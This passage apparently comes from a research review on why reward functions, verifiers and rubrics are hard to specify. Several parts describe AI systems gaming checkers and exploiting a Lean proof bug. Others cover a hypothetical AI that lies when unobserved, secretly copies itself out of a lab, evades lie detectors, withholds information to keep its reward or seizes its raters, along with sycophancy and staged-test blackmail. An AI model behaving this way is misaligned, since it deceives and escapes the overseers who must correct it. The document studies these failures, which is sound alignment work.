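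The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the human figure covers all kinds of road, intersections are more dangerous per kilometre than most, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. But a gap of 2,000 times is large enough to remain after correcting for these differences. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, and including it would mostly have made the crash penalties even weaker. With ten time steps a second and a discount factor of 0.9, which one of the papers used, a penalty just over four seconds away counts for only 1 percent of its full value.

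A better defence is that a heavy crash penalty can ruin training. An untrained agent that crashes constantly may learn to avoid the penalty by never moving. Designers who knew this could have set a low penalty on purpose. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could instead start from a better driver, or raise the penalty gradually as the car improves. That seems right for a car people will ride in, but a low penalty may have been a reasonable shortcut for a simulated prototype. We can't tell from the audit what reward the same engineers would write for a car on the road.

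Knox and colleagues also found it difficult to write parts of a driving reward themselves. One natural measure of progress, the fraction of the route covered, gives the same score to a car that always stops halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second car.

### Designers with more time

The participants in the Hungry Thirsty study worked alone for an hour, but a professional team can revise a reward for months. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes two hand-written rewards that worked very well. At the start of an OpenAI project on the video game Dota 2, experts on the game chose and weighted a set of signals, and the team reported adjusting them only a handful of times afterwards. Sony's team for the racing game Gran Turismo first rewarded progress around the track. When the opponent was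 fast enough, the agent followed it instead of risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking.

Both teams used the kind of shaping that the driving audit criticises, and both produced agents that beat champions. But a game has an undisputed winner, so the teams could always compare the tuned reward with the result they wanted. Driving has no such result, so the researchers had no true reward for comparison in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), where 14 robotics experts revised driving rewards over four rounds. They counted seven kinds of bad behaviour, including collisions and driving off the track.

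Controlled studies of people writing rewards are still rare. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used Hungry Thirsty again and had 11 practitioners choose between ready-made rewards. So it helps to look at rewards that experts wrote for other researchers to use, because those experts had time and a reason to be careful.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports on the rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both co-wrote the paper. But the researchers also wrote simple scripts that scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place, which is clearly not walking. In a separate set of care tasks, a robot got a high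 score for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm hard enough to cause severe pain. A second score in the same benchmark, meant to reflect the patient's preferences, did register the problem.

### Tests and answer checkers

For language models, people mostly write verifiers and rubrics instead of weighted sums. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic scoring, finds that verifiers aren't easy to write even for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. When rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is right at least 99 percent of the time, but on average they reject between 7 and 14 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject between 42 and 65 percent of correct answers. Many of these rejected answers are in a format the programmer didn't expect, such as "0.5" instead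 of "1/2".

Unit tests tend to fail in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. In one surveyed study, an automated attacker looked for incorrect repairs to real software that would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Rejecting good answers mostly slows training, but a model that finds bad answers that pass will learn to produce more of them, which is more worrying.

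*Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the official verifiers for several recent benchmarks. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, people wrote the checks for each task by hand. For 36 of 106 tasks, the checks still gave full marks to the correct solution after one block of its changes was removed. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 verifiers accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One of them was supposed to grade a list of genes by its precision, the share of the listed genes that belong there. But the program ignored wrong genes, so a model could add any number of them without lowering its score.

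Terminal-Bench 4.0 had much better results, with confirmed faults in only 6 of 66 tasks. These counts include only faults the auditors could demonstrate, so the true numbers could be higher. The range suggests careful authors can write much more reliable verifiers than others do, but even the best set had confirmed faults in about one task in eleven.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the verifiers in two benchmarks miss changes that nobody asked for. Both benchmarks grade agents that work in software, for example by sending payments or editing records. Abrich edited correct runs by leaving out a step, entering a wrong value, or adding an unrequested change. The verifiers caught every omission and every wrong value. But in one test they accepted all 36 runs that filled in an extra field on a form, and in another they accepted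 all six runs that made the same change twice.

This is the missing-attribute problem from the driving audit, and it also explains why a robot smashes a vase on its way across a room. Designers think about the change they want and forget to say that everything else should stay as it was. In Abrich's case, some of the repairs were easy. Adding one line to each task template to count the changes rejected all six duplicates and still passed every correct run. A verifier's author could have written that line at the start, but would first have had to imagine an agent doing the job twice.

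*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, also reports a successful repair. An agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as its reward learned to put long strings of increasingly complex code into its answers, which led the language model that did part of the checking to approve them. After the researchers added a style check, the cheating stopped in later runs. They found the fault only because they had trained a model against the verifier, which many benchmark developers never do.

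### Rubrics by doctors and lawyers

The people who write rubrics are often experts in the subject but not in machine learning. Doctors know what a good medical answer contains, but they may not know how a list of weighted criteria behaves as a score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to look for faults in 1,135 criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. By majority vote, the models classified 56 percent of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 89 percent of the rubrics as missing something the question called for.

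Those percentages are weak evidence on their own. The five models agreed only slightly better than chance on which criteria were faulty, and no doctor checked their judgments. Dixit and Hosseini also ran a test that doesn't depend on opinions about the rubric. Many criteria give full marks if an answer does "at least one of the following". The researchers split each of these into separate items, so that an answer meeting one of four conditions got a quarter of the points, then regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points.

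The physicians may have meant exactly what they wrote, in which case the original scores were right. But a small choice of wording had a large effect, and probably not all of the physicians had thought about it. The ranking of six models stayed the same, which supports using the benchmark to compare models. It is weaker support for using the scores in training, where they are used to choose between different answers to a single question.

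*Rubricon* (2026) also reports that the human-written answers in the original HealthBench don't score highly under its own expert rubrics. Perhaps the writers were in a hurry, or the rubrics require more than a good answer needs. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), rubrics with more criteria were at first better at telling sound medical answers from ones with invented content, but the benefit levelled off as the lists grew.

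Other evidence is more favourable to human authors. For *PRBench* (2025), experts in finance and law wrote rubrics, and independent experts reviewed each criterion. The two groups agreed 93.9 percent of the time. That is high for professional judgment, but a reviewer who marks each criterion as valid or invalid is much more likely to notice a bad criterion than a missing one.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics help language models choose the better of two answers. It used difficult pairs, in which the worse answer was often longer or better presented. For each question, two people separately wrote a rubric, and a senior reviewer combined the two, keeping only what both supported. With these rubrics, the models' choices matched human preferences 27 percentage points more often than with rubrics the models had written themselves.

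People can evidently write useful criteria when they work carefully and someone checks the result, conditions that the participants in the one-hour study didn't have. But Zhang and colleagues tested only whether a rubric picks the better of two existing answers. Their results are evidence of agreement on the pairs tested, but not that the answer scoring highest on a rubric would be safe.

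## Is the difficulty a lack of skill or a limit in principle?

Experts write better scores when they have more time and when someone checks their work. But several researchers think that for many tasks no team could write a correct score, however skilled or careful, because it would need to see the system's motives or list situations that nobody has met yet. A few tasks require neither, and hand-written scores work well for them.

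### Where hand-written scores work

The rules of chess settle who has won, so scoring only wins and losses captures everything important that designers want from a chess program. Mathematics has an equivalent in proof checkers such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof written in Lean's formal language follows from the rules of logic.

*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in Lean. The model wrote a group of complete proofs for each formal statement, and a proof earned the success reward only if Lean accepted all of it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds a score for each step. Lean reports where a proof first goes wrong, and the trainer counts that step and every later one as wrong. The model learns more from this than from a single result per proof, and nobody has to guess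 what progress looks like. But a valid step may not help finish the proof, so scoring steps brings back a little of the risk of rewarding means as if they were ends.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned to find Lean proofs on a much larger scale. Its training data came from 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2024).

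Chess and formal proof had exactly defined goals before anyone trained an AI on them. The scorer also has all the relevant information. A valid proof is valid however the model found it, whereas a working bug fix may have side effects that no test checks for. Because the checker does one narrow job, it has few loopholes.

Formal proof checking has some loopholes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a command called "apply?" report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. The fix blocks every fake proof of that kind, whatever the theorem. Few repairs to a rubric or a driving reward are as complete. Even so, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which also uses Lean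 as its source of reward, argues for auditing finished proofs at the kernel level.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants whole numbers for which a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. If the numbers must be positive, the problem is hard, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481. If the formal version leaves out "positive", a model can answer with 0, 0, 1 and 1, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. Software that translates 80 million statements will almost certainly make many mistakes like this. They do limited harm in training, because proving the wrong theorem is still practice at proving theorems, but they matter when someone relies on the result. Designers still have to specify what they want, but with a proof checker they only have to get one fairly short statement right, and another person can read it.

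### Lying and being caught lying

Most tasks don't have a scorer that sees everything relevant. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that a large class of rewards will fail for this reason. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the system visibly does or on the state of the world. The term covers almost every reward in the research literature, including programs that check results and reward models that read a finished answer.

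The argument starts from the fact that no supervisor catches every lie. An unnoticed lie earns at least as much reward as an honest success, so the reward always supports the rule "be honest unless you can get away with lying" but only sometimes supports "be honest". Over many updates, training moves the system towards the rule with the exception. A system that plans well can then apply that rule to things it never did in training. Byrnes's main example is an AI that would secretly copy itself out of the laboratory if it were sure that nobody would notice. A copy outside the laboratory with money and computers could help it with almost any goal, including winning video games or writing a good scientific paper.

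A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that every lie gains 1 point and supervisors take away 10 points if they catch it. If they catch half of all lies, lying loses 4 points on average, and training discourages it. But if the system can recognise situations where the chance of being caught is only 5 percent, lying there gains half a point on average. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the break-even chance of being caught from 10 percent to 1 percent, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

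Developers could also stage false opportunities to misbehave and punish the system for taking them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change the system's goals. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several escape attempts will still walk out if a riot leaves the front door open, because the punishments taught the prisoner only which attempts fail. The system also may not settle on plain honesty just because it is the simpler rule. Byrnes points out that game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

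One commenter on the post made two good replies. The first was that the supervisors, who might include other AI systems, only have to be good enough that the system can't exploit them systematically. The second was that current training rewards behaviour over fairly short periods, so a secret plan whose benefits come much later goes unrewarded. The commenter thought the conclusion should be only that this might happen. Byrnes answered that people often make plans for decades ahead without ever having been rewarded for a plan that long, and that the claim is only about what the system would want if it were sure of escaping notice. That condition makes the claim easier to defend but less alarming, because a system that never finds a safe opportunity may never act on the wish.

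The argument also leaves open rewards that depend on the system's internal activity. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) took a step in this direction by training small classifiers, called probes, to detect signs of a false claim in a language model's internal activity. They used similar probes to reward the model for withdrawing or correcting such claims. The full system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. But only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it.

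The reward also depended only on the trained model's text, rather than on its internal activity. During training, the probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed that text, so the trained model could have raised its reward by writing text that produced the rewarded activity in the frozen copy. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy, how freely the model explores and how close it stays to the original.

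Another commenter objected that, even with a probe that read the trained model's own activity, the rule "be honest unless you can get away with lying" would score best if the system could also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees, and adds that some rewards for internal states, such as a reward for curiosity, make alignment harder. The argument is therefore strong against scores based only on behaviour, but whether designers can write a better kind of score is an open question.

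### Gaps in the contract

Even a scorer with complete information about what happened would also need information about what people think of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would perfectly align the worker's interests with the employer's, but economists have found over decades of research that people can hardly ever write one.

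Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean it to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Some gaps in contracts exist because the parties didn't think of everything, some because doing so would have taken too much effort, and some because no court could check the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each in reward design, where the equivalent of a term that no court can check is a reward that nobody knows how to implement. They conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

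Gaps matter more in training than in ordinary business because training searches for them. A model can make millions of attempts, and an automatic scorer can easily label every one, but people can judge only a tiny share. The model learns more about what the scorer rewards from every label, but only the human judgments can give the scorer new information about what people want. More computing power increases the number of labels much faster than the number of human judgments. Training a second AI to look for cheating helps with cheats that people would recognise, but it can't settle a truly doubtful case, because nobody has yet decided the right answer.

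On this view, the trouble is missing information, which a more skilful programmer would also lack. But trade continues despite gaps in contracts because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, law and custom fill them. A court can assume that the peas should be edible even without a clause requiring it. The two suggest building AI that can fill gaps in a reward the same way. That was a distant hope in 2018, but current language models know a great deal about what people would take for granted. Often the information exists but isn't used in the score. For instance, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, almost any judge would have known it was wrong.

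The parties to a contract also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Designers do something similar when they start with a rough score and correct it as they go. This approach may be less reliable if the system is capable enough to interfere with the corrections. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a robot that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information from them to keep the old one.

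The argument shows that no fixed list of cases will be complete. It is weaker against a score based on general knowledge of what people want, such as a good judge would give. But designers would then need a judge that stays accurate under sustained optimisation, which is also hard to build.

### A wrong picture of the system

Designers choose a reward by imagining what the system will do with it, so they can choose the wrong one even if they know exactly what they want. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) formalize this by describing what a person wants as a set of expectations. Each expectation limits how often the system should be in certain situations; for example, it should never be on the table.

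The person also has beliefs about what the system can do and what its actions will cause. A reward looks right to the person if, given those beliefs, every policy they think it might produce would meet their expectations. The reward is misspecified if some policy that maximises it in the real world fails to meet one of those expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases every reward that looks right to the person is misspecified.

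The proof is a small example. A robot can press one of two switches, after which it can do nothing more. The left switch leads to an unsafe state and the right switch to a safe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse.

1. To look right, a reward must pay more for pressing the left switch than the right.
2. A robot that maximises any such reward presses the left switch.
3. The left switch really leads to the unsafe state.

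A reward that gave the right switch a higher score would work, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake. More skill at writing rewards wouldn't help, because the supervisor is wrong about the switches.

The example has limited reach because its framework attaches rewards to an action in a situation, and the robot can't act after pressing a switch, so only the press can be rewarded. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the confusion would be harmless, because a robot that knew the wiring would press the right switch. This is a good reason to reward results instead of methods when the system knows more than its designers. But Byrnes's argument is about scores that reward visible results, so designers who follow this advice need some other way to discourage hidden misconduct.

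Rewarding results doesn't help with outcomes that the designers wrongly believe are impossible. Someone who thinks a robot can't jump won't include a penalty for landing on the table. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the robot should treat the reward as evidence of what the person expects, because those expectations still make sense when the beliefs behind the reward are false. The robot can then ask about any expectations that are in doubt. Theirs would ask whether the supervisor cares about the switch or about where it leads, which the supervisor could easily answer. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against treating a written reward as final, but it does little to show that a designer who can answer questions would fail.

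### Goals that a reward can't express

The most literal limit is that some tasks have no suitable reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. A summary of the work for DeepMind gives the example of a robot that should go all the way round a small grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise.

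Clockwise and counterclockwise trips have to score equally well, and better than anything else. A clockwise step and a counterclockwise step must therefore each be a best move in every square on the route. But the reward can't depend on which way the robot was going before, so a robot that steps back and forth between two squares also makes a best move every time. It gets as much reward as one that completes the circuit.

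Such cases aren't especially rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in tiny environments that mostly had four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient method for finding a reward whenever one exists, but it requires an exact description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, which designers of real systems rarely have. They further show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the system will operate may therefore be unable to choose a correct reward.

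Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) offer the most complete reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They show that if preferences over whole histories of what happened meet four standard conditions of rational choice, a suitable reward always exists, provided that it can depend on the entire history. A fifth condition is needed only if the reward must depend on the latest step alone. Designers can easily repair the circuit example by including the direction of the robot's last step in its situation, then giving 1 point for continuing and 0 for turning back. The problem mostly disappears for language models, because a scorer usually reads the whole answer before giving a score.

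Even with memory, a reward can't capture every goal. The independence condition, one of the four, requires that if people prefer plan A to plan B, they still prefer it when each is mixed equally with the same third plan. Bowling and colleagues show that goals that include a limit can violate this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while averaging no more than 10 complaints a month.

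| Plan | Earnings | Complaints | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 12 | No |
| Half A, half C | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 3.5 | 7 | Yes |

Plan C is a very quiet service that earns 1 and gets 2 complaints. The company prefers A to B, but it prefers B to A once it runs C half the time. A reward with a fixed fine per complaint can't reproduce these preferences, because B scores higher than A with any fine below 0.5 and lower with any fine above it, whether or not the company also runs C. Many safety rules are limits of this kind, so this case matters more in practice than the circuit. Designers can often find a fine that works well enough, but they have to find a new one when conditions change.

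Goals that involve randomness or incomparable values are also hard to express as a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note that a reward has to rank every pair of outcomes. Someone who thinks happiness and justice can't be compared still has to compare them, because giving them equal scores judges them equally good.

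The proofs behind these limits are solid, but the limits explain few of the failures researchers have seen. An exact reward existed for the task in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, and experts still wrote bad ones. The theory also allows a boat-racing reward that gives points for finishing the race.

### What human instincts show

The innate drives that Byrnes treats as an existence proof seem to be a counterexample to any claim that a fixed reward can't produce a decent agent, since many people are kind and honest even when nobody is watching. *Reward Function Design* illustrates this with an all-powerful being, Omega, who offers worsening bargains. On the first day, Omega offers to prevent 100,000 HIV infections if it may also put an annoying speck of dust in a distant alien's eye. By the tenth day, it offers a cup of bubble tea for permission to vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens.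 Byrnes would accept the first bargain but refuse the later one, even though nobody would ever find out. An AI that had learned only from visible results would have learned to accept any bargain that benefited it.

Byrnes explains the difference by suggesting that the brain rewards and punishes thoughts. People feel pride when they imagine a friend's approval, perhaps thousands of times a day, so behaving well brings a reward even in private. Although the genome can't contain the concept of a particular friend, it can build a crude detector for something simple, which the brain can extend to related ideas. For example, a newborn brain may be able to recognise a large spider in view, but no gene could directly detect the belief that a spider is somewhere in the room. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to send the same alarm in both cases because they have so much in common.

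If this account is right, it weakens two of the arguments for a limit. The reward depends on more than behaviour, and it doesn't need a list of cases because it uses the learner's concepts. It also can't be very long, because the whole human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and innate drives can account for only part of that. Marklund and colleagues suggested that describing a single good outcome for an electricity grid might take terabytes, but their theorem is about an agent capable enough to maximise its score, which no human is close to being.

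The example is much weaker evidence that people could write such a reward. Evolution needed a long search to find it, and if an engineer had wanted agents that spread their genes, humans would count as a case of misalignment because they use contraception and adopt children. We regard the result as a success because we judge it by the values we got from evolution, whereas AI designers need to produce values they have chosen in advance.

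The human reward system isn't reliable even by our own standards. Byrnes points out that the pride that encourages good behaviour also makes it pleasant to mock a stranger's jeans. Some people feel little compassion, and others lose it when they gain power over someone. Evolution could continue despite such failures because a single badly motivated animal can do only limited damage. The damage may not be so limited when designers test rewards on very capable systems.

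## Can the goal be learned from people's judgments instead of written down?

Most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, but few could write a rule for scoring jokes. If people recognise what they want better than they can describe it, developers could collect their judgments and have a program learn how to score from them. Nobody would have to list every situation in advance, and the scores could reflect knowledge that people can't put into words.

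### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps, which developers often repeat as the model changes:

1. The language model produces answers, and people judge them, typically by choosing the better of two.
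2. Developers fit a reward model to those choices.
3. Reinforcement learning makes answers that the reward model scores highly more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse, because developers know roughly how often people prefer each answer and want the scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B. If P is 80 percent, A should score ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 points, more than B. A network fitted to tens of thousands of pairs can't match every one exactly. It learns which features preferred answers tend to have, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

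Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result that the reinforcement learning step would reach if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

A weaker penalty for drifting means a larger β. Suppose A and B were equally likely before training. With β = 1, the gap of 1.39 points makes A four times as likely as B, matching the raters' 80–20 split. With β = 3, A becomes 64 times as likely. A large β therefore exaggerates people's preferences, which helps when those preferences are right.

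### Early hopes and what followed

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues proposed learned rewards as a general approach to alignment. They argue that rewards are hard to design partly because users understand their own goals only implicitly. Their proposal separates learning what to achieve, which requires people, from learning how to achieve it, which the algorithm can do alone.

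The proposal assumes that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If judging is easier, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves, which is difficult to do by demonstration.

Leike and colleagues also point out that if acceptable behaviour is possible, a suitable reward must exist, because a designer could in theory reward the agent only when its whole history so far is acceptable. Nobody could write out every acceptable history, so the practical question is whether a network can learn to recognise them.

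In 2022 Leike, who was working on this method at OpenAI, explained in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* why the early results were encouraging. Leike had thought the method reasonably likely to fail even on Atari games, but it worked. A later project on summarising text showed that a model could learn a goal as vague as writing a good summary.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. About 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes improved people's ratings as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have. Leike would have been amazed by an improvement equal to making it five times larger. There were also few enough episodes that people could have labelled each one by hand.

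Those results are old, and they came from models much weaker than the people judging them. Leike's later assessment, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), describes a worrying period in early 2025, when several models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning deceived people or cheated on tests. Fairly simple training then greatly reduced such behaviour. After Anthropic added some examples of good behaviour, some training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, the rate at which its models did things like blackmail in staged tests fell almost to zero.

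Leike mainly measures progress with an automated audit, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result, but calls this measure very imperfect. Leike also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers. Leike considers alignment unsolved for systems whose work people can't understand, because developers still rely on reading what their models do.

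### A written reward as evidence

Developers can also learn about the goal from a written score. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a robot treat its designer's reward as a clue to what the designer wants. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment, and infers which goals would explain that choice. The rule is

P(goal | written reward) ∝ P(goal) × e^(β × V) / Z

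V is how well the robot would behave in training, judged by that goal, if it followed the written reward. Z adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so V matters only in comparison with the alternatives. β is how good the designer is at writing rewards, and P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has only dirt, grass and the target. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered.

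Suppose the designer could write only two rewards, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass. In this invented example, the route the designer prefers is worth 3 and the other is worth 1. If β is 1 and both preferences seemed equally likely beforehand, a designer who writes the dirt reward is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to prefer dirt as grass.

Two designers might both prefer dirt, while one hates lava and the other doesn't mind it. Training doesn't involve lava, so V and Z are the same for both, and the written reward gives no evidence about which designer wrote it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible goals, so it goes around the lava.

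In simulated grids where lava covered 5 percent of the test map, the cautious robot largely avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. Avoiding lava was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to need to ask their designers follow-up questions. The method also needs a set of possible goals that includes something close to the real one. It assumes that designers' errors are simple and unrelated, but in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, most participants made the same kind of error, ranking moments instead of thinking about how rewards add up.

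### Raters who share a mistake

Errors that raters share are a problem for learned scores too, because they don't cancel out over many comparisons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors, and better learning only reproduces them more accurately. He concludes that a system that perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill those people.

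It follows from the formulas that a good learner copies raters' errors. Suppose a user has a false belief, and 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, after training it will agree 60 percent of the time with β = 1, 88 percent with β = 5 and 98 percent with β = 10. Agreeing with users who are wrong is called sycophancy, and OpenAI blamed a 2025 episode of it partly on giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

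Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. The effect nearly disappears if the starting model is almost certain to state the facts correctly whatever the user believes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions can cause a similar problem. If those conditions shift many raters' judgments in the same direction on some kind of question, the reward model will probably learn that bias.

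An experiment with automatic checkers supports the distinction between random and consistent errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) trained models on arithmetic using deliberately faulty checkers. Checkers that consistently rejected some right answers did about as much harm as random errors. Checkers that consistently accepted some wrong answers could stall training or make performance collapse, depending on which wrong answers they accepted.

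Some errors come from what raters can't see. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who used people's judgments of flat images to try to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the object and the viewer, because this looked the same in the images as reaching for the object. In another study they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

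This makes it less certain that judging is easier than producing. To support the claim that judging is easier, Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* cites a test at a machine learning conference where separate committees reviewed the same papers. They agreed on 77 percent of accept-or-reject decisions, although reviewing a paper takes about 12 hours and writing one takes more than 1,000. That agreement is impressive, but committees that share a blind spot will also agree.

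### Would shared mistakes be fatal?

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a dialogue between two alignment researchers about Yudkowsky's claim. One doubts that a slightly inaccurate score would be catastrophic. The other replies that small errors are fine if they stay small everywhere, but that in some situations people's ratings are very far from what they want. Even everyday judgments can be quite far off. For example, a visitor to a theme park may spend 95 percent of the day in queues, but queues may take up only 30 percent of their memory of it.

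The gap could be disastrous with a much more capable system. If the system has come to aim for high ratings, it might lock its raters into suits that force them to press the approval button. Training can punish such an attempt only while the real raters are still free to disapprove. A system that understood this would behave well in every simulation, then seize the raters when it had the chance.

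The doubter hopes the system will generalise by the right amount. If it is penalised for stabbing and shooting people, it might learn to respect people's bodies without going on to learn that only ratings matter. Respect for people's bodies is the simpler idea, and it could form before the system understood how ratings work.

This is close to Turner's hope that good desires will form early, and both depend on the unsettled question of what models learn from a score. Yudkowsky's conclusion is about a system that perfectly maximises its ratings, and the evidence that models pursue their scores so generally is patchy. But a habit of agreeing is enough to make a model sycophantic, even if it doesn't maximise its ratings.

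Developers can also correct an error once they know about it. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that is the smallest change to a learned reward that stops sycophancy from increasing. But people have to identify the error and decide to penalise it, so this remedy brings back some hand design.

### What behaviour can't reveal

A program can correct people's errors only if it can identify them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a program can't do this from behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

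Their first theorem shows that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

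When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action is worth 0 | Acts the same way whatever the rewards are |
| To do exactly what they do, with 1 for each of those actions and 0 for any other | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
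| To avoid doing what they do, with −1 for each of those actions and 0 for any other | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way.

A sensible explanation needs more detail than the absurd ones. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support this claim but leave it as a conjecture.

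People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, and that people couldn't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Designers can build in similar assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

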